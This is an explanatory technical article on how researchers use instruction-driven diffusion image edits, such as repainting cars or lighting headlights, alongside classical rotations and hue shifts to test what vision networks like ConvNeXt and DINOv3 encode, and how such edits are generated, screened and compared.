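# Prompted image edits as tests of what vision networks encode

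## Vision networks, their features and the ways of testing them

A vision network is a computer model that takes in an image as a grid of numbers and computes something from it, such as the name of the object in the picture. It does this through many layers, each of which turns one large array of numbers into another. Engineers choose the general form of the layers, but training sets the millions of weights inside them. Nobody decides in advance what the intermediate numbers stand for, so researchers have to find out by experiment. One recent kind of experiment uses prompted edits, which are changes that a generative model makes to an existing image by following a written instruction.

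In *How Far Does a Shared Linear Map Go?*, Krey, Neukirch and Strodthoff (2026) gave an image editor photographs of grey cars with the instruction "Change the car's body color to bright blue", plus a request to leave the lighting, reflections and background alone. The editor is a diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise in steps. The original and the edited image form an edit pair. The researcher runs both images through the same vision network and compares the numbers at each layer. The network's weights stay fixed, so any difference inside it comes from a difference between the two images. Whether that difference shows that the network "represents colour" is harder to establish and depends on what the phrase means.

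### From pixels to features

The backbone is the part of a vision network that turns an image into features, before any final classification layer. One example is ConvNeXt, which Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) introduced in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*. It is a convolutional network, so it applies the same small grids of weights at every position in the image. The Base version has 89 million parameters. It first cuts a 288-by-288-pixel image into 4-by-4-pixel squares and turns each square into a list of 128 numbers.

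The network then processes the grid in four stages, each a series of identical blocks. According to *Slimmable ConvNeXt* (2026), a block combines each number with its counterparts in a 7 by 7 neighbourhood, then combines the numbers at each location with one another, and adds the result to the block's input. Between stages, the network halves the height and width of the grid and doubles the length of the list of numbers at each location.

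| ConvNeXt-Base stage | Grid of locations | Numbers per location | Pixels per location |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 × 72 | 128 | 4 × 4 |
| 2 | 36 × 36 | 256 | 8 × 8 |
| 3 | 18 × 18 | 512 | 16 × 16 |
| 4 | 9 × 9 | 1,024 | 32 × 32 |

Such a grid of lists is a feature map, and the list at one location is a feature vector. The second stage yields 1,296 short vectors, and the last stage yields 81 long ones. Each last-stage vector corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels but depends on a much wider area, because every block brings in numbers from neighbouring locations. A unit is a single neuron or channel, such as one of the 1,024 entries followed across the whole grid. "Unit" also means a single learned feature of a sparse autoencoder, a model trained to express a layer's features as a combination of a few active units from a large set.

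A common way to compare two feature vectors *a* and *b* is cosine similarity:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The numerator is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) score exactly 1 although one is twice as long as the other, while (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 0.96. The measure therefore depends on the relative sizes of the entries but not on their overall scale. For the blue car, one would compute it at each location between the vectors for the original and edited images. Values well below 1 over the doors and close to 1 over the sky would fit a change confined to the car.

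To classify an image, ConvNeXt averages the 81 late vectors into one, rescales the result to give a vector *z* of 1,024 numbers, and computes a score for each class *c*:

score(*c*) = *w*(*c*) · *z* + *b*(*c*)

Here *w*(*c*) is a list of 1,024 learned weights and *b*(*c*) is a learned offset. The classifier picks the class with the highest score, so only differences between scores matter. Suppose it has to tell apart the 196 car models in Stanford Cars, the collection from which Krey and colleagues took their car photographs. The differences between 196 lists of weights span at most 195 dimensions, so *z* can change a lot in the remaining dimensions, at least 829 of the 1,024, without affecting which car model the classifier picks.

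### Training with labels and without

Much of the work with edit pairs compares ConvNeXt with two other backbones. SwinV2, from Liu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Swin Transformer V2*, has similar stages but is a transformer. Where ConvNeXt uses fixed grids of weights, a transformer uses attention, which mixes information between locations in proportions that depend on their content. SwinV2 restricts this mixing to local windows. Both networks learned from labelled photographs, mainly those of ImageNet, whose standard version has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. (The very largest SwinV2 models also went through a training phase without labels; the other sizes did not.)

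In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) describe training a vision network without labels. The team at Meta selected 1,689 million images from about 17 billion public Instagram pictures and added other image collections. They trained the network to produce matching outputs for different crops of the same picture and to predict the features of patches hidden from it. They then compressed the model, which has 6.7 billion parameters, into smaller ones. Krey and colleagues gave DINOv3 input images 224 pixels wide and took features from three depths. The features form a 14 by 14 grid with 768 numbers per location at all three depths, whereas ConvNeXt's grids get coarser and hold more numbers per location at greater depth.

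Training with labels favours features that separate the classes, and paint colour does little to separate one car model from another. A backbone trained without labels might therefore be expected to treat colour differently. Comparing DINOv3 with the other two does not by itself isolate the effect of labels, however, because DINOv3 also differs from them in its data and architecture.

### Observing and intervening

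Older tests of features use unedited images. A researcher runs a large collection of photographs through the network, records each unit's activity and looks for a pattern. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) scored how well individual units matched a set of visual concepts, and used the scores to label units as detectors of objects, parts, scenes, textures, materials or colours. A simpler method is to collect the images that activate a unit most and look for what they have in common.

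Linear probes are observational too, though they usually draw on many units at once. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on the features of a frozen network. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, wrote it as

*f*(*h*) = softmax(*Wh* + *b*)

where *h* holds the features, *W* and *b* are the probe's own weights, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. They likened probes to thermometers placed at many points in a model. In ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, a probe for the ImageNet class was wrong on 94% of validation images at the earliest block they measured and on 31% at the last.

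Deeper layers cannot contain more information about the picture, since each one computes only from the layer before, but they can put that information in a better format. Alain and Bengio illustrated this with a photograph of a lion printed as raw computer code. The code contains the whole picture, but no person could quickly recognize the lion from it. A linear probe finds only what a weighted sum of the features can pick out, which may not be everything they contain. A successful probe also doesn't show that training put the property there. On a small network for handwritten digits, probe error fell from 8% to 2% across layers that still had their random starting weights.

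A more basic weakness of observation is that ordinary photographs cannot easily separate features that occur together. A unit that is strongly active on photographs of snow may respond to snow, but it may equally respond to large white areas, cold scenes in general or skiers, all of which tend to appear with snow. More photographs would contain the same correlations. A probe trained to pick out snow scenes has the same problem, since it can do well by detecting whiteness alone.

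An interventional test changes the image and measures how the unit's activity responds. If the activity stays the same when the skiers are removed from the slope, skiers were not driving it. Replacing the snow with pale sand, or putting a white sheet over a bed in a warm room, helps distinguish between other explanations, such as snow and whiteness. Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, combined observation with intervention. Their system can retrieve the 15 ImageNet validation images that activate a unit most, form a hypothesis, and test it on generated or edited pictures, for example by adding antelope horns to a horse. They note that labels derived from observation alone are often unreliable as causal descriptions. Interventions can also be ambiguous if the edit changes more than intended. If an editor removes the skiers but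 also darkens the slope, either change could explain a difference in the unit's activity.

### Responding, carrying information and using it

"The network represents colour" can stand for three different claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The weakest claim is that the features *respond* to a change, meaning that they differ between the two images of an edit pair by more than the editing process alone would produce. Testing this requires only the edit pair, a measure of difference, and a no-change control, which is an image passed through the editor without a requested change.

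Features *carry information* about a property if one can predict the property's value from them alone on new images. Probes test for this. The network *uses* the information if it affects the network's decision. Testing this requires changing something and observing the output.

Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, found much the same divisions in philosophy, neuroscience and computer science. They point out that an internal state can hold relevant information in an easily decoded format and still play no causal part in behaviour. The fields differ on whether to call such a state a "representation", and the paper leaves the question open. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, makes a similar point about probes, noting that features may contain information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses.

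If an edit changes the decision, the features that led to the decision must have changed too, so use implies response. Little else follows automatically, so the claims do not form a simple order from weakest to strongest. Features might shift in a different direction for every car painted blue, in which case they would respond to the edit but a linear probe would find no common sign of blueness. A probe might tell winter from summer by whiteness, yet those features might not change if an edit changed the season but kept the colours fixed. Features can also respond without affecting the decision. When Krey and colleagues trained a classification layer for the 196 car models on top of a frozen backbone, its accuracy stayed stable under prompted edits such as new body paint.

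The best-known case of a network encoding more information than it uses concerns shape and texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos and Michaelis, 2018) tested networks on images that combine the shape of one thing with the surface of another. Shown a cat with elephant skin, a ResNet-50 gave its highest probability to "Indian elephant". *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) then examined whether such networks lose the shape information or keep it but rely more on texture. It used 1,200 such images, with 16 kinds of shape and 16 kinds of texture. A ResNet-50 gave the shape's label 16.3% of the time and the texture's label 41.1% of the time, but a linear probe on the same network's last feature map identified the shape 66.2% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing.

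The probe had an advantage because it was trained on conflict images with shape labels, while the network had seen only ordinary photographs. Even so, the features contained enough information to identify the shape, and the network's final step mostly did not extract it.

Results on conflict images do not show that these networks ignore shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object that these images carry over contours and colours along with the texture, and spread the texture across the background as well as the object. They instead removed one cue at a time. A ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when texture was smoothed away, but only 28% when the image was cut into a 6 by 6 grid and the pieces were shuffled, which destroys local shape. A newer version of ConvNeXt kept 65% under the same shuffling. The ResNet-50 therefore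 relied heavily on local shape. The finding of Hermann and colleagues is best limited to conflict images, where much more shape information was available than the networks' decisions reflected.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained classifiers on composite images to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds. In 95% of the images, the bird appeared against the matching background, water or land. Accuracy in the group with the lowest accuracy, such as waterbirds on land, was 73.8%. When a plain grey background replaced the scenery, the same classifier's worst-group accuracy rose to 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a model trained on grey backgrounds. The network had learned features for recognising the bird, but its final layer gave too much weight to the scenery. Retraining only that layer on a small set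 of images without the correlation made the classifier rely more on the bird.

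## How a prompted edit is made and checked

Replacing the background in a composite image of a bird is simple because the bird and the background began as separate pictures. A photograph of a parked car has no such layers, so to turn the wheel rims red, an editor has to find the rims, paint plausible red metal under the existing light, and leave the rest of the image unchanged. Diffusion editors usually alter other parts of the image at least slightly.

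### Removing noise under a text condition

A diffusion model learns from images to which its developers have added noise. Couairon, Verbeek and colleagues (2022), in *DiffEdit*, write a noisy image as

*x*(*t*) = √*α*(*t*) · *x*(0) + √(1 − *α*(*t*)) · *ε*

where *x*(0) is the clean image and *ε* is random noise. As the timestep *t* rises, *α*(*t*) falls from 1, which means no noise, to nearly 0, which means almost nothing but noise. In training, a network receives the noisy image and the timestep and has to predict *ε*.

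To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes the noise in steps. At each step it predicts the noise, calculates the clean image that prediction implies, and mixes this estimate with a smaller share of the predicted noise. Suppose *α* is 0.64, one entry of the image is 1.0, and the network predicts a noise value of 0.9 for it. The implied clean value is (1.0 − 0.6 × 0.9) / 0.8 = 0.575. If *α* at the next step is 0.81, the entry becomes 0.9 × 0.575 + 0.44 × 0.9, or about 0.91. The network then predicts the noise in this slightly cleaner image, and the process repeats until *α* reaches 1. Many models run this process on latents, smaller grids of numbers that a separate network compresses images into and decodes back into pixels.

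The text acts on every one of these predictions. In the model that Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, worked with, a text encoder turns the prompt into a series of vectors, roughly one per word. Each location in the image then computes how well it matches each word and takes in a weighted average of information from the words. This is cross-attention, and the weights are

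*M* = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*)

where *Q* comes from the image locations, *K* comes from the words, and *d* is the length of the vectors they compare. The weights for a single word form a map over the picture. For the word "bear", the map is strongest on the bear. Hertz and colleagues also observed that the early steps already settle the layout of the picture.

Newer editors often use a close relative of this procedure called flow matching, though people still call them diffusion models. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), training mixes the image and the noise in the proportions *t* and 1 − *t*, and the network learns to predict the image minus the noise. That difference is the direction from the noise towards the image, and a run of ten steps makes ten moves, each in the predicted direction.

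### Adding the photograph as a second condition

A text-to-image model can draw a car with red rims from a prompt alone, but a model that edits a photograph of a particular car needs the photograph as input along with the instruction. *InstructPix2Pix* (Brooks, Holynski and Efros, 2022) compresses the photograph into latents and stacks them with the noisy latents as extra input at every step. *Diffusion Model-Based Image Editing* (2024), a survey, credits InstructPix2Pix as the first system that learned to edit from instructions such as "Remove the hat". Earlier methods needed a description of the finished picture.

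To make the output follow both conditions more closely, InstructPix2Pix uses classifier-free guidance. The model predicts the noise with and without a condition and then exaggerates the difference. With two conditions, the formula is

*ẽ* = *e*(∅, ∅) + *sI* · [*e*(*I*, ∅) − *e*(∅, ∅)] + *sT* · [*e*(*I*, *T*) − *e*(*I*, ∅)]

Here *e*(*I*, *T*) is the noise prediction given the photograph *I* and the instruction *T*, and ∅ marks a condition that the model does not receive. *sI* and *sT* are the guidance scales for the photograph and the text. Brooks and colleagues blanked out the photograph in 5% of training examples, the instruction in another 5%, and both in a further 5%, so one network can make all three predictions.

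The formula comes from splitting up the probability of an edited image *z*:

log *P*(*z* | *I*, *T*) = log *P*(*z*) + log *P*(*I* | *z*) + log *P*(*T* | *I*, *z*) + constant

The noise predictions stand in for the slopes of these terms. The image scale multiplies the slope of the term that measures how well *z* fits the photograph, and the text scale multiplies the slope of the term that measures how well the instruction describes the change from *I* to *z*. If both scales equal 1, the formula reduces to *e*(*I*, *T*).

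An example with invented numbers shows the effect of raising the text scale. The instruction is to paint the car blue, the image scale is fixed at 1.5, and the example uses one entry on the car door and one in the sky.

| Noise prediction | Door | Sky |
|---|---|---|
| Neither condition | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Photograph only | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Photograph and instruction | 0.54 | 0.505 |
| Guided, text scale 5 | 0.85 | 0.675 |
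| Guided, text scale 10 | 1.05 | 0.70 |

For the door at a text scale of 5, the sum is 0.20 + 1.5 × 0.30 + 5 × 0.04 = 0.85. Doubling the text scale to 10 doubles the instruction's contribution at the door from 0.20 to 0.40, and its much smaller contribution in the sky from 0.025 to 0.05. Guidance amplifies any difference the instruction makes to the prediction, including differences in places where nobody asked for a change. The final picture does not change in proportion to the text scale, because each step starts from the result of the one before.

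Brooks and colleagues usually got the best results with text scales between 5 and 10 and image scales between 1 and 1.5. They also found that an edit that follows the instruction more closely tends to keep less of the original, so they adjusted the scales for each picture to balance the two. This works well for making attractive edits, but in an experiment on features it would add a confounder, because guidance would be stronger for some cars than for others. A researcher can still vary a scale on purpose to make an edit gradually stronger. Guidance is also slow, requiring up to three passes through the network at every step of an edit, according to *Guidance Free Image Editing via Explicit Conditioning* (Noroozi, Ramos and colleagues, 2025).

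### Keeping the rest of the picture in place

Simply changing a word in a text-to-image model's prompt tends to change the whole picture. Hertz and colleagues note that adding "white" to "dog" often alters the dog's shape, even when the random starting noise is the same. Their method, Prompt-to-Prompt, runs the old and new prompts side by side from the same noise. At each step it copies the cross-attention maps from the old run into the new one, so the new words affect the same parts of the image as the old ones did. Copying the maps at every step can preserve too much of the old picture. When they changed "bicycle" to "car", the result was still a bicycle. Stopping the copying partway through lets the shapes change.

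Prompt-to-Prompt works best on pictures that the model generated. Editing a real photograph first requires finding starting noise that leads back to it, a process called inversion. Hertz and colleagues reported visible distortions in some of their test images. Lowering the guidance made the reconstruction more accurate but limited how much they could edit.

DiffEdit instead works out where the edit should go. Couairon and colleagues add noise to the photograph and ask the model to predict that noise twice, once with a text for the desired picture ("zebra") and once with a text for the existing one ("horse"). The predictions differ mostly on the animal's body. The method averages the differences over ten samples of noise, rescales them to run from 0 to 1, and keeps the locations above 0.5 as a mask. It then generates the new picture inside the mask and, at every step, restores the original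 outside it:

*ỹ*(*t*) = *M* · *y*(*t*) + (1 − *M*) · *x*(*t*)

In this formula, *M* is the mask, *y*(*t*) is the picture under construction, and *x*(*t*) is the original photograph at the same noise level. The masks usually extend somewhat beyond the object, which helps the new content blend in but also lets a strip of background change. A mask can also be too small. If an edit turns on a headlight, some of its light should fall on the road, and a mask that covers only the lamp would cut that light off.

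Researchers made these two methods for models that had never learned to edit. InstructPix2Pix instead trained a model on pairs of images from before and after an edit, and used Prompt-to-Prompt to make the pairs. Brooks and colleagues wrote edit instructions and new captions for 700 image captions and used them to fine-tune GPT-3, a language model, which then produced more than 450,000 more examples. For each pair of captions, an image generator made 100 pairs of images, with the share of steps that reused attention chosen at random. A filter kept at most four of these image pairs. It used CLIP, a model that scores how well images and texts match, to check that the two images resembled each other and that the difference between them matched the difference between the captions. An editor trained without this filter produced images that were less faithful to the input.

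An editor trained in this way learns from its examples which changes belong together. When Brooks and colleagues asked their editor, InstructPix2Pix, for boats on a lake, it also added ripples to the water, and when it added a city skyline, it added the reflection too. It also sometimes changed the image far too much or failed to isolate the object it was supposed to edit.

All of these methods date from 2022 and are now mostly of historical interest, but training on editing examples remains the standard approach. Qwen-Image, the 20-billion-parameter model behind Qwen-Image-Edit, receives the photograph in two forms. Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that can also process images, processes the photograph together with the instruction and produces features that represent what the scene contains. A compression network separately encodes the photograph as latents that preserve fine visual detail.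 According to the *Qwen-Image Technical Report*, the language model's features help Qwen-Image follow instructions better, and the latents help it preserve more of the original. Training combined editing with generating images from text and reconstructing input images. Every editing request also includes a fixed instruction to keep the result consistent with the original "where appropriate".

Even so, compression alone alters the picture. When the Qwen Team compressed and decoded ImageNet photographs without editing them, the results had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 33.4 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of about 5 levels on a scale from 0 to 255. This was the best score among the six compression networks they compared. Later training may add another bias, because the team fine-tuned Qwen-Image on pictures that people had selected for being clear, bright, detailed and photorealistic.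 The model might therefore brighten or sharpen a dull snapshot while changing the rims. A no-change control can reveal both effects.

*Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 Technical Report* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes work on the compression network that also fed into the newer Qwen-Image-2.0. *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that combine image understanding and image generation in a single model, as well as agents that plan an edit, carry it out with a generator and other tools, inspect the result and try again if it falls short. Retrying should reduce failures, but the number of passes through a generator can then vary from one photograph to the next, which complicates any comparison of their features.

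### One recipe and four edits

Krey and colleagues, the source of the blue-car instruction, used Qwen-Image-Edit-2511. Qwen, the model's maker, says it has less "image drift" than version 2509. SGLang's guide to running the model, *Qwen-Image-Edit-2511*, explains this drift as unwanted changes outside the edited region. Krey and colleagues ran the model for 10 steps with a guidance scale of 4.5 and a random seed of 42. Unlike InstructPix2Pix, this setup has only one guidance scale, so it has no separate control for faithfulness to the photograph. The scale's value cannot be compared directly with InstructPix2Pix's text scales because the underlying models are different.

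The seed determines the starting noise. Fixing it makes the edits repeatable but gives each photograph only one edited version. Brooks and colleagues got many different pictures from one photograph and one instruction by varying the noise. With a single seed, a researcher cannot tell how much of a displacement comes from the request for red rims and how much from the particular red rims the editor produced.

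The model needs about 57 gigabytes of memory, so Krey and colleagues split it across two graphics processors, and each edit took about 30 seconds. At that speed, one such pair would take about 28 days to apply all five of their car edits to the 16,185 photographs in Stanford Cars. Using several seeds per image would multiply that time by the number of seeds.

Each prompt specifies one change and usually lists what has to stay the same. The prompt for the rims is to make them red and keep the car's body, lighting, reflections and background "identical". The editing model receives this list as text, just like the request for red, and nothing in the process locks the pixels it covers, so the list helps only as far as the model has learned to follow it.

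The four edits below make quite different demands on the editor.

| Edit | What the editor has to supply | What could reasonably change with it |
|---|---|---|
| Red rims | A new colour on a visible surface | Reflections of the rims |
| Headlights on | Light in lamps that are already there | Glare on the bumper and the road |
| Side mirrors removed | The door, window or scenery behind them | The mirrors' shadows |
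| Police lights added | A new object, with its shape and position | Coloured light on the roof |

Changing the colour of the rims comes closest to a controlled change, since the rims keep their shape and position. To remove the mirrors, the editor has to fill in what they were hiding, and there is no photograph to check the result against. Adding police lights is even less constrained, because two acceptable results can differ in the size, design and placement of the lights. The displacement will therefore vary between cars for reasons that have little to do with how the vision network handles police lights.

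Some of the prompts also contain conflicting instructions. The headlight prompt specifies bright, illuminated headlights but also that the lighting be preserved exactly. The police-light prompt similarly combines flashing lights with unchanged reflections. Krey and colleagues' lamp prompt for the bedroom photographs avoids this conflict by allowing changes to the lamps "and the resulting illumination". One of their bird prompts specifies a bird preening its wing "in the same pose", although a bird has to turn its head to preen. An editor can't follow both parts of such a prompt, and the part it fails to follow may not be the same for every photograph.

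To check an edit that turns the rims red, a good no-change control would use the same model, number of steps, guidance scale and seed, but replace the request for red with an instruction to leave the photograph as it is. Comparing the two outputs then isolates the effect of the request as well as is possible with that editor.

### Screening out failed edits

Some edits fail because the image doesn't show the part to be changed, as when the edit is to switch on the headlights of a car photographed from behind. Krey and colleagues therefore used a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text, to check each edit before scoring any prediction based on it. The model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, receives the original image, the edited image and a description of the edit. It must describe the relevant area in at most 15 words and then answer yes or no.

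Under the instructions, the answer is yes only if the new property is clearly present and on the correct part. The answer is no if the property is faint or ambiguous, if the relevant part is hidden or outside the frame in the original, or if the change appears somewhere else. An edit also fails if it adds an object that the prompt didn't ask for. For example, if the prompt asks for a bedroom's lamp to be lit but the original has no lamp, adding a glowing one doesn't count.

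These rules catch misplaced edits but leave several gaps. Most importantly, they check only the requested change, so an image of a car with perfect red rims would pass even if the street behind it had been subtly redrawn. Detecting such side effects requires a second check on the area outside the target, and a simple pixel comparison would be enough to start with.

The rules also require only that the property is present after the edit, so a car that was already blue can pass the test for blue paint. The two images in that pair would hardly differ, and averaging such pairs with the rest would make the features look less sensitive to colour than they are.

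The editor and its judge may also make the same mistakes, because they are related. Qwen-Image uses a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model to interpret the photograph and the instruction, and the judge is a model of the same family and size. If these models tend to mistake a fog lamp for a headlight, the editor may light the fog lamp and the judge may accept the edit. A judge from another developer would make shared mistakes less likely, and people could check a random sample to estimate how many remain.

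Screening also changes which photographs are compared. Headlight edits pass screening mostly on cars seen from the front, while rim edits pass on cars with their wheels in view. If the features respond more strongly to one edit than to the other, part of the difference may come from the camera angle. Using only photographs on which both edits pass would remove this problem but shrink the sample.

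Krey and colleagues excluded failed edits from the success rate they reported for their predictions, so that a faulty target would not make a prediction count as wrong. They describe this filter as part of scoring, not assembling the training data. If failed edits remained in the training data, such as pairs in which the headlights never came on, the model would learn to predict too small a change.

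### How reliable current editors are

The broadest recent evidence comes from RISEBench++, a benchmark that Yang and colleagues released in October 2026. It tests 58 editing systems (34 open-source models, 19 closed models and 5 agents) on 1,000 cases written and checked by people. Scores depend on whether the system worked out the right change, preserved the appearance of everything else, and produced a plausible result. The best system, GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst, got 56.6% of the cases right.

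That figure is a poor guide to how often an editor fails to turn rims red, because the benchmark deliberately uses tasks in which the editor has to infer the result, such as how an object will look later or which pattern continues a sequence. Yang and colleagues found that working out the right change was the main difficulty, especially in tasks involving logic or several successive edits. A request for red rims or lit headlights specifies the result. Older benchmarks concentrate on such explicit requests, and Yang and colleagues argue that harder tests are needed as models improve.

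Their finding that recent models already preserve appearance well across many kinds of edit is more relevant for edit pairs. Open models such as Qwen-Image have made up much of the gap to closed ones, but closed models still generally perform better. However, people and Gemini 3 Flash, a multimodal model, scored preservation from what they could see. Both could miss a faint change in texture across the whole picture, and such a change could still shift a vision network's features. An editor with high preservation scores is therefore a sensible choice, but the network under study still needs a no-change control.

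For explicit edits, the most useful measure of reliability is the share of photographs that fail the screening for each edit, which researchers can calculate themselves. If 5% failed for red rims and 40% for police lights, for example, the two results would be based on very different selections of cars.

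## How prompted edits differ from rotations, colour shifts and masks

A classical transformation changes an image's pixels by a fixed formula that works on every photograph. A 90-degree rotation, for example, uses one rule to move every pixel to its new place. Alongside their prompted edits, Krey and colleagues used rotations, mirror images, added noise, greyscale, a 60-degree hue shift and solid coloured squares at fixed positions. They skipped the check by a vision-language model for all of these, since a formula always makes the intended change and a prompted editor may not.

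Researchers were measuring how features respond to rotations, colour shifts and masks years before anyone could edit a photograph by written instruction. Two concepts from that work, invariance and equivariance, also apply to prompted edits, though imperfectly.

### Invariance and equivariance

Let *φ*(*x*) stand for the features of an image *x*, and *gx* for the image after a transformation *g*. The features are invariant to *g* if, for every image,

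*φ*(*gx*) = *φ*(*x*)

They are equivariant if, for every image,

*φ*(*gx*) = *M*(*φ*(*x*))

where the function *M* depends on the transformation but not on the image. Invariance is the special case in which *M* changes nothing. Real networks satisfy either equation only approximately.

*Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) illustrates equivariance with HOG, a hand-designed set of features that records the directions of edges in each small cell of an image. Mirroring the image swaps the cells on the left with those on the right and, within each cell, swaps edges that lean left with edges that lean right. One can therefore work out the mirrored image's features from the original features alone.

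The second equation alone can be too easy to satisfy. If no two images share the same features, some *M* always exists, because it could recover the image from its features, transform it and compute the features again. Lenc and Vedaldi therefore look for a simple *M*, such as a matrix plus an offset, that works for all images.

Sometimes no *M* exists. *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations* (Sun, 2026) gives the condition for one to exist: any two images with the same features must still have the same features as each other after the transformation. Suppose the features record only brightness. Pure red and a dark grey both have a brightness of about 76 on a scale from 0 to 255. A 60-degree hue shift turns the red into yellow, with a brightness of about 226, but leaves the grey unchanged. Because the two colours started with the same brightness, no function of brightness alone can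 produce both results.

### Learned maps for flips, rescaling and rotation

Lenc and Vedaldi tested AlexNet, an early network with five convolutional layers. They transformed photographs, computed the features at one layer, applied a learned linear correction and passed the result through the remaining layers. The correction first moves each feature vector back to where it would have been in the original photograph, then applies the same small linear filters at every location. If the correction works, the network should classify the transformed photographs about as well as the originals. It misclassified 43% of the originals.

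| Where the correction acts | Horizontal flip | Vertical flip | Rescaling | 90° rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 44% | 75% | 61% | 75% |
| Layer 1 | 43% | 43% | 45% | 44% |
| Layer 3 | 45% | 46% | 49% | 47% |
| Layer 5 | 44% | 51% | 50% | 53% |

A linear map at the first layer almost completely undoes a vertical flip or a rotation. A map at the fifth layer recovers most, but not all, of the lost accuracy. Horizontal flips barely reduce accuracy even without a correction, which Lenc and Vedaldi attribute to invariance that the network learned in training. They say the same of rescaling, but their error rates don't support this, since the correction reduced the error on rescaled images from 61% to 50% or less.

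They also counted the channels that were approximately invariant, where the original value, once rescaled, could replace the corrected value with little loss of accuracy. The share of these channels rose from 54% in the first layer to more than 99% in the fifth for horizontal flips, but fell from 44% to 22% for 90-degree rotations.

From the third layer on, a correction map trained to preserve classification gave much lower classification error than one trained to match the features directly, even though the direct match came closer to the true features. A small error in the features therefore doesn't guarantee that the network will process them as it would the real ones.

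*Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023) criticises this approach for covering only affine maps (a matrix plus an offset), requiring separate training and giving results that are hard to interpret. Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, avoid fitting a map. They ask whether the features of the original and rotated images determine each other by any rule. For 4-by-4 images with two possible values per pixel, they could run all 65,536 possible images through a filter. A standard edge filter scored 1.00, the maximum, for a 180-degree rotation, because the rotation only reverses the sign of its output. It scored 0.20 for a 90-degree rotation, which rules out equivariance.

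Full networks have far too many possible inputs for this, so Schlesinger and colleagues compare the pattern of similarities among the original images' features with that among the rotated images' features. This second measure can miss a perfectly regular rule if the rule distorts distances between features. Both tests depend on knowing that the rotated image is exactly right.

### Property by property

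| Property | Classical transformation | Prompted edit |
|---|---|---|
| What produces the change | A known formula | A learned sampler that follows text |
| Same operation on every image | Yes | No, it depends on the content |
| Accuracy of the result | Exact, apart from rounding and interpolation | One acceptable version among many |
| Repeatability | Full, though added noise needs a fixed seed | Only with the same model, settings and seed |
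| Inverse | Exists for flips and 90° rotations, but not for greyscale or masks | None in general |
| Combining several changes | Follows a known rule | Follows no known rule |
| Singling out an object part | Needs a separate outline of the part | Possible from the instruction alone |

Whether a transformation has one exact result affects how a prediction can be scored. When Krey and colleagues had a vision-language model judge their predicted images, they showed it the result of a classical transformation as the exact answer. They showed it an edited photograph only as one valid example, and told it to accept a different shade or different lighting.

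Randomness in the editor also limits how well any prediction can do. Sun splits the average squared error of a predictor *G* into two parts:

E‖*Y* − *G*(*Z*)‖² = E‖*Y* − E[*Y*|*Z*]‖² + E‖*G*(*Z*) − E[*Y*|*Z*]‖²

Here *Z* is the original features, *Y* is the features after the change, and E is an average. The first part is error that no function of the original features can remove. The second part is the extra error from using a function other than the best one. Suppose that, for one photograph, half of all seeds produce rims that give a feature the value 3, and the other half produce rims that give it the value 5. The best prediction is 4, which still leaves a squared error of 1. Fixing the seed hides this spread. A classical transformation without added noise has no such spread, but the first part of the error can still be large if the original features lack information needed to predict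 the result, as in the brightness example.

Known rules for combining transformations provide ready-made tests. Two 90-degree rotations make a 180-degree rotation, and six 60-degree hue shifts restore the original colours. Krey and colleagues used such a rule to test a learned map for a 10-degree hue shift. Applying the map 36 times should have returned it to its starting point, but it broke down before then. Sun points out that such a failure is a fault in the fitted map, because the hue shifts themselves are certain to combine correctly.

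Prompted edits offer no comparable check. If an editor paints a grey car blue and then grey again, the second grey may differ from the first, and so may the reflections. Painting the car and then the rims may also give a different picture from painting the rims first.

Transformations can combine according to a rule and still have no inverse. For example, two blurs in a row equal one stronger blur, but the detail they remove can't be recovered.

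A mask changes an exactly specified set of pixels, but its effect on the features can still be hard to interpret. The largest square that Krey and colleagues used covers the same central pixels in every photograph, whether a door, a wheel or the bonnet lies beneath it. A mask matching the wheel's outline would cover the right area, but it would still add a solid blue shape with sharp edges while hiding the wheel, and either could change the features. Removing the wheel with an editor would avoid the artificial shape, but what the editor would put in its place is uncertain.

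### A hue shift and a blue car

HSV, a common way of describing colour, gives each pixel a hue (an angle on the colour circle), a saturation and a value (the largest of its red, green and blue levels). Red is at 0 degrees, yellow at 60, green at 120 and blue at 240. A 60-degree hue shift to a photograph of a grey car in front of a clear sky adds 60 degrees to every pixel's hue and leaves its saturation and value unchanged.

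The table gives invented but typical pixels as red, green and blue levels.

| Part of the picture | Original | After a 60° hue shift | What "paint the car's body blue" should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey body, slightly bluish | 120, 125, 130 | 125, 120, 130 | Turn it bright blue |
| Sky | 90, 150, 210 | 150, 90, 210 | Leave it alone |
| Red tail-light | 200, 40, 40 | 200, 200, 40 | Leave it alone |

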